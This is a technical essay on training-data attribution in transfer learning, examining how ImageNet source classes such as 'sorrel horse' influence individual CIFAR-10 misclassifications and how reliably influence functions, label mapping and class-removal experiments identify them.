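The order of the top classes is also less stable than one might expect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a regression with 75 weights, fitted to different samples of 2,000 prompts for a language model. Between samples, 77% to 80% of the weights kept the same sign, but only two to four of the five largest weights were the same. Grouping the training data helps a little. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces the predictions of models for tabular data to synthetic training tasks. The stability of its influence rankings across seeds and checkpoints rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for groups of tasks. Scoring whole classes may bring a similar benefit, but the scores still need to be checked.

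### Splitting the models in two

One check is to divide the 7,540 models at random into two sets of 3,770, use the first set to find the classes with the most negative influence on the dog image, and use the second to measure their influence again. The second set was not used to choose the classes, so the errors in its estimates are as likely to be positive as negative.

Suppose "sorrel horse" scores −0.090 in the first set and −0.085 in the second, while "zebra" scores −0.034 and then −0.004. With a standard error of about 0.010 in each set, the result for "sorrel horse" is replicated, but most of the first score for "zebra" was probably noise. The correlation between the two sets across all 1,000 classes would also show how much of the image's ranking is signal. In the normal example above, it would be only about 0.34. These checks don't require training another model, but Jain and colleagues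 do not report such a split for single images.

Feldman and Zhang made a similar comparison when scoring single training images on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They ran their selection twice, using 2,000 models each time, and kept pairs of training and test images with an influence of at least 0.15. The runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. They chose the threshold partly to limit selection bias, after seeing a clear drop in consistency around 0.1.

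The highest score expected from noise alone roughly predicts where that drop occurs. The analysis covers only same-class pairs whose training image the network had memorised, about 1.8 million in all. With 2,000 models, the standard error is at most about 0.024, and the highest of 1.8 million null scores would be about 4.9 standard errors above zero, or 0.12. Below that level, chance pairs start to mix with real ones.

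### Knockoffs for one wrong prediction

Knockoffs can also help explain a single misclassification, which is how Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use them in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They give every training item a knockoff, fit a regression to the model's probability for the wrong label, and keep an item only if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a set margin. They choose the margin by counting how often a knockoff's weight exceeds its item's by the same amount. They also decide separately whether to include each item in a run, which avoids the dependence created by fixing the number of classes.

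To test the method, Lin and colleagues planted training data designed to cause particular errors. For example, images with a small red square taught the network to give a chosen wrong label to anything with that square. Averaged over the errors in each experiment, 95% to 100% of the items the method flagged were planted, and it found 54% to 100% of the planted items. It therefore rarely flagged clean items but sometimes missed many real causes. In the ImageNet experiment, 5 of 5,025 groups of images contained planted data, and the method found 78% of them on average without flagging a clean group.

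An attacker designs planted data to have a strong effect, so an ordinary class such as "sorrel horse" may be much harder to detect. These experiments also did not involve transfer from a source dataset, but they do show that one can estimate false discoveries for a single error, and for the wrong label as well as the correct one. For Jain and colleagues' models, a rough estimate would only require repeating their knockoff calculation with the dog's probabilities instead of the task average, and looking at the bottom of the ranking.

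### A reliable influence can be small next to run-to-run variation

With enough models, we can be sure of an effect that hardly shows in any one of them. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how easily one can tell models trained with an item from models trained without it. In the simplest case, this is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation across runs. An influence of −0.05 with σ = 0.3 scores about −0.17. With 7,540 models, the estimate is seven standard errors below zero. But if we picked one run with the class and one without, the run with the class would give "dog" the lower probability only about 55% of the time. Comparing 20 runs with the class to 20 without it could easily miss the effect. Estimating the influence from more models would not change that 55%, because, as *MAGIC* notes, the variance between training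 runs stays the same however good the estimate is.

Two classes with the same average influence can also affect the runs differently. One might lower the probability of "dog" by 0.05 in every run, and another by 0.5 in one run out of ten. Panda and colleagues use a similar example to argue that no single number can rank influences for every purpose. A class might also leave the average unchanged while making the outputs more variable. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A difference in means would largely miss such a class, so the full distributions of "dog" probabilities in the runs with and without it are worth comparing.

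## Finding suspect classes without thousands of retrainings

When training thousands of source models would take too much compute, an investigator has to find suspect classes using one or two trained models. Gradient methods estimate how the trained weights would shift if a source image counted slightly more or less. Mapping methods are simpler, and count how many target images the source model assigns to each source class. Neither approach measures what happens when a class is absent from training, so a removal test has to check the suspects they identify.

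### From a source image to a target error

An influence function, a concept from 1970s robust statistics, is the rate at which a trained model's output changes as one training item gets more weight. The original version covers a single training stage. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extends it to transfer learning, to estimate how a source image affects the downstream model's loss on a target example. The loss measures error, and for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

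Transfer learning with fixed features uses three sets of weights. *W* contains the weights that both stages share, *U* is the source model's last layer, and Θ is the new last layer. *G*(*W*, *U*) is the average loss over the *m* source images, and *F*(*W*, Θ) is the average loss over the target training images.

If one source image *z* is given a small extra weight ε, source training minimises *G*(*W*, *U*) + ε*g*(*z*), where *g*(*z*) is the loss on that image. Each image already has a weight of 1/*m*, so setting ε to −1/*m* removes *z*.

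At the minimum, the gradient of the source loss is zero. Adding ε*g*(*z*) disturbs this balance, and the weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of *G*, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a small ε,

d(*W*, *U*)/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*g*(*z*).

The new last layer never uses *U*, so only the part of this result that belongs to *W* matters from here on. We call this part *a*.

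The target stage then fits Θ to the shifted features. Its gradient with respect to Θ must also stay at zero, which gives

dΘ/dε = −*F*_ΘΘ⁻¹ *F*_Θ*W* *a*.

Here *F*_ΘΘ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss with respect to the last layer, and *F*_Θ*W* is the matrix of mixed derivatives, which describes how a change in the features alters the last layer's gradient. We call this result *b*.

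The loss ℓ on the target example *t* changes because both the features and the last layer have changed, so the influence is the sum of the two effects:

I(*z*, *t*) = ∇_*W* ℓ(*t*) · *a* + ∇_Θ ℓ(*t*) · *b*.

As an invented example, let *W* and Θ be single numbers and ignore *U*. If *H* is 2 and the gradient of *g*(*z*) is 0.4, then *a* is −0.2. If *F*_ΘΘ is 1 and *F*_Θ*W* is 0.5, then *b* is +0.1. With target-loss gradients of −3 for *W* and 1 for Θ, the influence is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. With 10,000 source images, removing *z* should lower the loss by 0.7/10,000, or 0.00007.

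**A positive score here means harm**, because giving the image more weight raises the loss. The class influence that Jain and colleagues estimate by retraining has the opposite sign, so harmful classes have negative scores. Anyone reimplementing the method should know that one line of the appendix proof by Chen and colleagues omits the minus sign in the first formula above, although their final theorem includes it.

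### Computing the score

Inverting *H* directly is impractical because ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 137 trillion entries. Chen and colleagues avoid building the matrix by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that solves for *H*⁻¹ times a vector using only products of *H* with other vectors. Each product takes two backward passes through the network. The method requires a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, but the Hessian may have negative ones if the network has not quite reached a minimum. They therefore solve an equivalent problem with *H*² and add a small constant to its diagonal for stability.

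Scoring all the source images for a small CIFAR-10 network took 230 seconds on one V100 GPU. Estimating the source Hessian from 1,000 images saved time. In a test on a language model with 93.6 million weights, scoring took about 0.94 seconds per source sentence.

This method is well suited to diagnosing a single error because the compute-intensive inverse products depend on the target example and not on the source image. They need computing only once for the dog photograph, after which each source image requires one gradient and one dot product. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images separately would mean computing the inverse products 10,000 times, whereas the retraining estimator scores every test image using the same set of models.

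As with class influence, one can use any other differentiable output, such as the probability of "horse". A positive score would then mean that the source image makes that label more likely.

### When the target stage updates all the weights

In full-network transfer, the source weights are only a starting point. If the target loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from anywhere and the source data would have no influence at all. Neural networks have many minima, and training usually ends near where it began. Chen and colleagues represent this by adding a proximity term to the target loss:

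*F*(*W*, Θ) + α‖*W* − *W*₀‖²,

where *W*₀ is the source-trained weights and α is a small positive number, 0.01 in their experiment. The actual training has no such penalty. They add it afterwards so that the final weights depend on *W*₀ in a way they can differentiate.

Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating as before gives the change in the final weights. Let *M* be the Hessian of *F* over Θ and *W* together, with 2α added to the diagonal entries for *W*. The changes in Θ and *W* are then

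*M*⁻¹ (0, 2α*a*),

where *a* is the change in the source-trained weights.

With only one weight and no last layer, the formula multiplies *a* by 2α/(*h* + 2α), where *h* is the curvature of the target loss. If the target loss is flat in that weight, *h* is zero and the whole source change remains. If *h* is 1 and α is 0.01, only about 2% remains. So the source data keeps its influence mainly in directions that the target data barely constrains.

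An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general idea. When they tripled both the number of target images and target training steps, the average size of the influence scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

### How well the scores predict retraining

The tests used much smaller problems than ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers to distinguish birds from frogs, then adapted it to the other eight classes using 5,000 images. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the source task was to classify the digits 0 to 3, and the target task was to classify the other six. The researchers removed single source images, retrained, and compared the change in loss over the whole target test set with the change predicted from the summed scores.

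| Experiment | Correlation with the actual change in loss |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed features | 0.62 |
| MNIST, fixed features | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, all weights updated | 0.40 |
| MNIST, fixed features, no Hessians | 0.17 |

The last row replaces every inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to comparing gradients directly. The inverse Hessians therefore seem worth the heavy computation they require.

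These correlations are high enough to make the scores useful for ranking, but the scores were checked against limited retraining. After removing an image, Chen and colleagues continued training from the existing weights, for 100 steps in the MNIST experiment and 6,000 source steps in the fixed-feature CIFAR-10 experiment. Jain and colleagues start every source model from random weights. Continuing from trained weights avoids much of the run-to-run noise, which makes the effect of one image easier to detect, but it may miss an effect the image had early in training. The correlations are also for total loss over a test set, and could be much lower for a single misclassified image.

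Chen and colleagues show two individual errors. In one, the model labels a car "cat", and the source image with the highest score is a bird. In the other, it reads a 5 as a 6, and the highest-scoring source image is a 2. Both source images are poor quality, and a person could easily misread them. But Chen and colleagues do not report removing either image to see whether the error goes away, and it isn't obvious why a bird image would lead the model to label a car "cat".

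They also removed the 10% of source images with the highest positive scores from the bird-and-frog dataset. Accuracy on the target task rose from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. This is weak evidence that the scores identify harmful images. The eight target classes have 8,000 test images, so the gain is about 17 more images classified correctly. If accuracy varies between seeds as much as it did in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.21 points, the same as this gain. The experiment also seems to have measured accuracy on the same test images used to compute the scores, which would favour the method.

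### Adding up image scores to score a class

Derivatives add, so the influence of a group of source images is the sum of their separate influences. To score the class "sorrel horse" on the dog photograph, one would sum the scores of the roughly 1,300 images in that class. Multiplying the sum by −1/*m* gives the predicted change in loss from removing the class.

The scores for individual images are also useful. Jain and colleagues report that the most harmful ImageNet images are often mislabelled, ambiguous or otherwise misleading. If a few such images account for most of a class's score, correcting or removing them may be better than removing the whole class.

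Summing the scores is riskier because each score assumes that the rest of the data stays in place, whereas removing a class takes out all 1,300 images at once. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, illustrate the problem with a cluster of points in which removing any one point hardly changes the model but removing all of them changes it noticeably.

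They tested how much this matters using logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups were chosen to be coherent, for example by taking points with similar features. They removed each group and retrained the model. The summed scores ranked the effects of these removals very well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes of the effects were often far off.

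The sums usually underestimated the effect, but for the loss on a test example, this held only for groups whose removal raised the loss. Removing a harmful class lowers the loss, so the sum could either underestimate or overestimate its effect.

Summed influence can underestimate the effect of removing a group, for example when the group consists of *k* identical copies of one training point. Koh and colleagues show that a more accurate approximation, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed points, equals the summed influence divided by 1 − *kq*, where *q* measures how much one copy contributes to the curvature of the loss in its own direction. If *q* is 0.009, the sum is within 1% of this approximation for one copy, but for 100 copies the divisor is 0.1 and the sum is ten times too small.

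The correction is largest when few of the remaining points lie in the same direction as the removed ones. This is a concern for ImageNet classes. "Sorrel horse" is only 0.1% of the dataset, a smaller share than any group in these experiments, but removing it removes every example that trains the source model to output that label. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial datasets in which the summed influence and the more accurate approximation had opposite signs. They left open whether their good rankings would carry over to neural networks.

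The derivative can also miss a class that has a close substitute, because it describes a small change to the full source dataset and so approximates leave-one-out removal. The score also comes from one source model and one downstream model. Computing it for several independently trained pairs would show whether a class's score is stable, and ten pairs would still take far less computation than thousands of retrainings.

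### Larger models and longer training

Most later work on gradient methods concerns language models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the proximity term but replaces the iterative solution with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It then adjusts the eigenvalues of the combined matrix to fit the gradients better. Once these matrices are computed, each new query takes little computation.

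Their printed formula omits the minus sign, so **a positive score means the source image helps**, the opposite of Chen and colleagues' convention. Two programs that implement essentially the same idea could therefore rank the same source images in opposite orders.

In Bao and colleagues' speed test on a small language model, EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds to score 500 training examples for one query, after about 70 minutes of preparation. Conjugate gradients took 914 seconds. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from conjugate gradients, compared with 0.22 for a plain dot product of gradients. Conjugate gradients is itself an approximation, so these correlations don't measure agreement with retraining. The test also involved only one training stage.

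They checked the proximity assumption on two pairs of language models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size. The weights of an image classifier transferred from ImageNet to 32-by-32-pixel photographs might move further, but the distance would be easy to measure before relying on the formula.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the two-stage score could find sentences that state a fact the fine-tuned model was asked about. It did better than the single-stage score and word matching when the constant added to the curvature was small, but it was far from perfect. A relevant sentence also may not be the cause of the model's answer. In their case study, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article explains that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie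 from Japan. The article is clearly relevant, but it is hard to see how it caused the mistake.

Another approach follows the training run step by step, which avoids assuming that training reached a minimum. Leaving an image out of one update shifts the weights slightly, and each later update enlarges, shrinks or rotates that shift. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the estimated change in the loss on *t* is

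η_*s* ∇ℓ(*t*) · (*I* − η_*T*−1 *H*_*T*−1) … (*I* − η_*s*+1 *H*_*s*+1) ∇ℓ(*z*),

where the image *z* is missing from update *s*, η is the learning rate (the size of each step), *H* is the Hessian at each later step, and *T* is the total number of steps.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine where such estimates go wrong. The largest avoidable error they found came from using the SGD formula for models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both with actual retraining:

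| Model and learning rate | Correlation, SGD formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on MNIST, 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST, 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST, 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Even the correct formula was nearly useless for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate. It approximates each step by a straight line, and the errors grow with step size and accumulate over the rest of the run. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each training image without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so users could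 use them to identify which scores to distrust.

They did not study transfer from a source dataset, where removing a class would probably be harder. Jain and colleagues trained each source model for about 10,000 updates, and a batch of 1,024 images contains about two from each of the 500 classes. Removing a class therefore changes most of the updates, starting from the first, whereas Deng and colleagues' retraining tests left one image out of a single update. Training on the target dataset then adds more updates. Bao and colleagues mention SOURCE, a method of this type that can handle several training stages, but they could not compare it with their own because its code was unavailable.

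### Label mapping and feature mapping

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity Drives Productivity*, avoid gradients altogether. Their aim is to make source training cheaper by leaving out classes that the target task does not need. Label mapping enlarges the target images to the size the source model expects, runs them through the model, and counts the labels it gives them. The score of a source class *C* is

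score(*C*) = the sum over target images *t* of 1{source model labels *t* as *C*}.

If the source model labels 300 CIFAR-10 images "sorrel horse", that class scores 300. Zhang and colleagues discard the classes with the lowest scores and train a new source model on the rest.

Feature mapping does the same without needing source labels. It first groups the source images into *K* clusters with similar features, usually 2,000, and computes the average features *c*_*k* of each cluster. It then assigns each target image to the cluster with the nearest average:

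*r*(*t*) = the *k* that minimises ‖φ(*t*) − *c*_*k*‖,

where φ(*t*) is the list of features that the source model computes for *t*. A cluster's score is the number of target images assigned to it. Using 500 or 1,000 clusters made little difference.

A small network can choose the classes for a larger one. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores with ResNet-18 and trained the larger ResNet-101 on the classes that remained. The small network doesn't need to be very accurate. They also tried one with about half a million weights and 40.8% accuracy on ImageNet. When it and ResNet-18 each discarded half the classes, 91% of the discarded classes were the same. For the pets task below, as many classes could be removed with this network as with ResNet-18.

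The table gives the largest share of the source dataset that each method removed without lowering accuracy on the target task. The results are for fixed-feature transfer (which the paper calls linear probing), averaged over three runs.

| Target task | Label mapping | Feature mapping | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 80% | 85% | 20% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 65% | 65% | 15% |
| Food | 65% | 55% | none |
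| Cars | 65% | 60% | none |
| Textures | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| Flowers | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Human actions | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | none |

A classifier of cat and dog breeds needs only a fifth of ImageNet's classes, which makes sense given how many of those classes are animals. CIFAR-10 includes vehicles as well as animals, and less of the source dataset can be removed. The advantage of label mapping is also less clear for CIFAR-10, because GraNd, a method that chooses training images by the size of their gradients and ignores the target task, also removed 40% of the source dataset without loss. For pets, GraNd could remove only 25%.

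With label mapping, removing 60% of the classes and training ResNet-101 on the rest took 2.4 hours, including the training of the small network, compared with 5.4 hours for training on all of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues put the time for the method of Jain and colleagues at more than 500 hours, close to the original figure of just under 20 days. However, the source models from Jain and colleagues' method can serve many target tasks, while label mapping requires a new one for each task. When Zhang and colleagues chose classes for several tasks at once, they could remove fewer.

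Nobody has compared the accuracy of the two methods directly. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not repeat the experiments of Jain and colleagues because these required too much computation and the list of removed classes was not public. (They also describe Jain and colleagues' method as leave-one-out, although it trains on random halves.) Their results therefore show that label mapping takes far less computation, but not that it chooses classes as well.

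### Why label mapping may keep the class that causes an error

Label mapping discards classes that target images rarely resemble. But a class that misleads the model about a particular image probably resembles that image or others like it. Label mapping probably assigns many of CIFAR-10's horses to "sorrel horse," so that class would score high and stay in the source dataset, and any errors it causes on dog images would remain. The flying lawnmower that Jain and colleagues found is similarly harmful because it is shaped like an airplane. This is an inference from how the score works, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether label mapping removes the causes of individual errors.

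The score also can't represent harm. It is a count, so it can't be negative, and a score of zero means only that the source model gave no target image that label. Suppose a class receives 300 target images, helps the model classify 280 of them and causes errors on the other 20. Its score is 300, the same as if it had helped with all of them.

Keeping such a class may be right, since even "sorrel horse" helps with CIFAR-10 overall. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the highest-scoring classes first, accuracy fell considerably after they removed only 10%. High-scoring classes are therefore useful as a group, even if one of them makes a few images harder to classify.

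Label mapping may still remove some harmful classes. As Zhang and colleagues removed more of the source dataset, accuracy on several tasks rose slightly before it fell, and they attribute the rise to the loss of harmful classes. These may be classes like "bookshop", which is near the bottom of Jain and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking and which few CIFAR-10 images are likely to resemble. Alternatively, a network with fewer irrelevant classes to distinguish may be able to use more of its features for the relevant ones. In that case, each discarded class may have done little harm on its own.

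For one misclassified image, resemblance could be a good way to find suspect classes rather than to decide which classes to keep. One could list the source model's ten most probable classes for the dog photograph. Most would presumably be dog breeds, and a horse among them would be an obvious suspect. Gradient scores for the images in that class could then suggest whether the class makes "dog" less likely or "horse" more likely. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this combination, and it could miss a class that shaped the features but doesn't resemble the photograph enough to make the list. But it would take minutes and leave only a few classes to test by removing them and retraining.

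## Removing one suspect class and checking the misclassified image

Jain and colleagues retrained without "sorrel horse" to see whether the dog photograph's error became rarer, and then tested 14 source classes more systematically. Results improved for most of the images they checked but worsened for about a third, and 20 runs per condition are too few to distinguish most of the individual results from chance.

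### The dog photograph

Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, "sorrel horse" has the most negative influence on this image of a dog. Jain and colleagues ran both training stages 20 times with the full source dataset and 20 times without the sorrel horses, and plotted the share of runs that gave the image each label. Models trained with the full dataset often called the dog a horse, and more models called it a dog when the class was removed.

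In the text they say only that the correct label becomes more frequent, but with so few runs the size of the change matters. As an invented example, suppose 4 of the 20 full-dataset runs label the image correctly. If 12 of the 20 runs without "sorrel horse" label it correctly, chance is an unlikely explanation (Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.02). If only 8 do, the p-value is 0.30, and removing the class may have had no effect.

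Jain and colleagues expected removing a single class to matter only in rare cases, so any correction is somewhat surprising. The dog image may be one of those cases, because the confusion is obvious and has a single obvious source class.

This example was also chosen for display. The main figure has three images, all of which improved without the most negative class. If the researchers picked the dog partly because it did badly in the same 20 full-dataset runs, we would expect it to do a little better in any new set of 20, with or without sorrel horses. The appendix shows three more images that improved and one that got worse. These examples show that removing a class can help or hurt, but not how often it helps.

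### Fourteen classes, removed one at a time

Jain and colleagues removed each of 14 classes in turn to estimate how often removal helps. The classes were six animals ("sorrel horse", "Arabian camel", "Persian cat", "ostrich", "starfish" and "tailed frog"), three boats ("fireboat", "ocean liner" and "gondola"), three road vehicles ("limousine", "minivan" and "trailer truck"), "pool table" and "rapeseed". They ran the fixed-feature pipeline 20 times without each class and compared the results with 20 runs on all of ImageNet. That makes 300 runs, or roughly 300 GPU-hours at an hour per source model, which is about a twelfth of the GPU time used to train the models for the influence scores.

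They first took the 30 most negative pairs of a source class and a CIFAR-10 image. In 26 of these, the class was one of the 14. They then took the eight "most influenced" images for each of the 14 classes, 112 in all. For each image, they counted how many of the 20 runs gave the correct label with and without the class. The paper gives percentages, and the counts in brackets are reconstructed from them.

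| Correct label after removing the class | 26 most negative pairs | 112 images, eight per class |
|---|---|---|
| More often | 61.5% (16) | 53% (59) |
| Less often | 34.6% (9) | 34% (38) |
| Equally often | 3.9% (1) | 14% (15) |

(No three whole numbers that add up to 112 give exactly the percentages in the last column. The counts shown come closest.)

The paper doesn't say whether "most influenced" means most negatively influenced. The context suggests it does, because the paragraph introducing the test is about negatively influenced images, and the conclusion is about removing "the top negative influencer". But elsewhere in the same appendix, "most highly influenced" describes images that a class helps. If the 112 include images with positive scores, removal should have made those worse, and the 53% would understate how well the negative scores work. What follows assumes the 112 images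 have negative scores.

### How strong the evidence is

If removing a class had no effect, an image would be as likely to improve as to get worse. Ignoring ties, 16 results were better and 9 were worse, which gives a two-sided sign test p-value of about 0.23. A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 23% of the time even if the influence scores were useless for finding repairs. The observed share of improvements is 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 80%. If the true share is 64%, a study would need about 100 independent pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

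The larger set has nearly that many. For 59 against 38, the p-value is about 0.04, but the test assumes that the images are independent, and they aren't. All eight images for a class depend on the same 20 runs without that class, and all 112 depend on the same 20 runs with the full dataset. One ship photograph could also be on the lists for "fireboat", "ocean liner" and "gondola" and be counted three times. Jordan found that errors on different images are nearly independent across runs, which suggests that the dependence may be mild, but his networks had only one training stage. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes for images of the same class would raise the p-value to about 0.1.

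The two sets are also not separate pieces of evidence. If the 112 images are the most negative ones for each class, they include all 26 pairs unless one class accounts for more than eight of those pairs, which is unlikely. Without the 26 pairs, 43 images are better, 29 are worse and 14 are the same (p is about 0.13). The direction is the same as before, which is mildly encouraging.

For a single image the uncertainty is much greater. When a model labels an image correctly about half the time, the correct share in two sets of 20 runs differs through chance alone with a standard deviation of

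√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.16.

A class would have to change the share by about 0.31, or six runs out of 20, before the difference reached two standard deviations. The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, at the usual 5% significance level and with correct shares centred on one half, is roughly:

| True rise in the correct share | Runs needed with the class, and again without it |
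|---|---|
| 0.10 | 390 |
| 0.20 | 97 |
| 0.30 | 42 |
| 0.40 | 23 |

Twenty runs can therefore reliably confirm only a very large repair. Comparing average probabilities would usually be more precise than comparing counts of correct labels, and the runs already produce these probabilities. If the probability of "dog" has a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, the typical difference due to chance between two sets of 20 runs falls from 0.16 to 0.09.

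The published percentages also leave out the size of each change. An image that goes from 2 correct runs to 18 counts the same as one that goes from 10 to 11, though only the first is a useful repair.

### Why a third of the images got worse

Chance could account for nearly all of the variation between images. Suppose removing the class raises every image's probability of being classified correctly from 47.5% to 52.5%. With 20 runs with the class and 20 without it, we would expect 56% of images to do better after removal, 32% to do worse and 12% to tie. This is close to the 53%, 34% and 14% found for the 112 images. If removal had no effect, we would expect 44%, 44% and 13%.

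These counts could come from a small benefit to every image with no real harm to any, or equally from large repairs to some images and real damage to others. The sizes of the changes would help distinguish the two. If all the true effects are small, few images should change by more than six runs.

For the example that got worse, Jain and colleagues instead suggest that losing the class's images can outweigh the benefit of removing the class. This is reasonable, but the general effect of having less data seems too small to reverse a strongly negative score. If class effects simply add up, the bound derived earlier for random halves applies, and an average class changes the probability of the correct label by at most 0.002. The same bound makes it unlikely that the scores were misleading merely because they compare a class with an average replacement. The lost images are a better explanation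 if these particular images helped the network in ways that the influence score did not capture.

One could test this by running the comparison on ImageNet minus about 1,300 images drawn at random from the other 999 classes, instead of on the full dataset. Both sets of runs would then have source datasets of the same size, and only one would lack sorrel horses.

A more serious problem is that the scores come from models trained on 500 classes, while the removal test compares 1,000 classes with 999. A class can behave differently in the two settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sorrel horse" lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.20 when "zebra" is absent but raises it by 0.05 when "zebra" is present, perhaps because a network that has to tell the two apart learns to rely less on body shape. About half of the random halves contain "zebra", so the measured influence is roughly

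(−0.20 + 0.05) / 2 = −0.075.

That score is clearly negative, but the full dataset always contains "zebra", and removing "sorrel horse" from it lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.05. The score is correct as an average over random halves but misleading for the full dataset. Perhaps more often, a substitute class would cancel the effect of removal, and the image would be equally likely to appear better or worse.

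Li and colleagues argue for comparing an influence estimate with a reference for the same intervention before calling a disagreement an error. In their clothing classifier, removing an image and giving it more weight produced different rankings even when they computed both effects exactly. By this standard, the 14-class experiment doesn't directly test the influence scores. A direct test would take new random halves that contain "sorrel horse", replace that class with a random absent one, and retrain. But someone who wants to repair a model trained on all of ImageNet still needs the comparison that Jain and colleagues made.

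Some evidence suggests that scores estimated from halves of a dataset can predict the effects of removing images from the whole. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels on random halves of CIFAR-10's training set and used them to predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full set. Across many test images and several ways of choosing what to remove, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. The agreement was closer within each way of choosing, including one that took the images with the most negative weights. One ImageNet class is about 0.1% of the source dataset, well within the 0.02% to 2.6% that they removed.

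These experiments had no second training stage, however, and many of the removals had large effects, which are easier to predict than the effect of removing one class among 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues also report that datamodels fitted on different subset sizes are better at predicting different kinds of removal. The scores may still be useful despite the mismatch between 500 and 999 classes, but nobody has measured how much it reduces their accuracy in transfer learning.

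The test also counts correct labels, while the scores measure probabilities. If removing the class made "dog" more probable but "horse" remained the top prediction, the test would record no change.

### Removal tests in other settings

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 14-class experiment. The closest recent result concerns segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) reports that removing the single name "sky" from training raised a model's mean intersection over union on a set of 150 classes from 20.5 to 46.9. This score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper's explanation is that pixels belonging to other classes had been assigned to "sky".

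This effect is much larger than anything one would expect from "sorrel horse", but the mechanism is different. In the segmentation model, "sky" competes directly with the other labels for each pixel. In transfer learning, the "sorrel horse" output is removed with the old last layer, so the class can affect the dog's classification only through its influence on the remaining features. The segmentation result shows that one class can greatly harm others, but it is not evidence that this happens in transfer learning.

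One of that paper's experiments also suggests a useful refinement. The researchers split 171 classes into two halves and trained one readout on each, ignoring the pixels of the absent half, so the two readouts learned to name different classes from the same images. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so ignoring that label would mean dropping the photograph, but one could keep the photographs by merging "sorrel horse" with another class. If merging corrected the dog's classification as effectively as deletion did, the correction would not depend on removing the photographs.

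Ilyas and colleagues had more success with the opposite test, which looked for training images whose removal would make a model misclassify a test image. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the highest weights, retrained, and estimated how many had to be removed before the average model misclassified the test image. They then made the group 20% larger as a safety margin. When they retrained without these groups, the average model misclassified the test image in over 90% of cases.

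The success rate was higher partly because they enlarged each group until the prediction was likely to change, whereas Jain and colleagues always removed exactly one class. One could search for repairs the same way, by removing the one, two, four and then eight classes with the most negative influence on the dog, retraining several times at each step, and stopping when most models labelled it correctly. This would also remove a substitute such as "zebra" if its own score was negative enough to be among those eight. Removing more classes would make it harder to tell which of them mattered.

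### A control from the same runs

The 14-class experiment lacks a control showing how often results on an image improve when an unrelated class is removed. The 61.5% rate means little without this figure. If the 20 full-dataset runs happened to do badly on the dog image, results on that image would seem to improve no matter which class was removed. Removing any class might also help slightly because the network would have fewer categories to separate.

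Jain and colleagues could compute the control without training anything new, since every downstream model can label all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the dog, they would check how often the models trained without "pool table", "starfish" or "rapeseed" get it right. Testing each of the 26 pairs against the 13 other removed classes gives 338 comparisons, and they would exclude those where the class also has a clearly negative influence on the image. If 60% of the images improved in these comparisons too, the influence scores would have added almost nothing, but if only 40% did, the original 61.5% would look considerably better. The original and control figures use the same full-dataset runs, so an unlucky set of those runs would affect both about equally.

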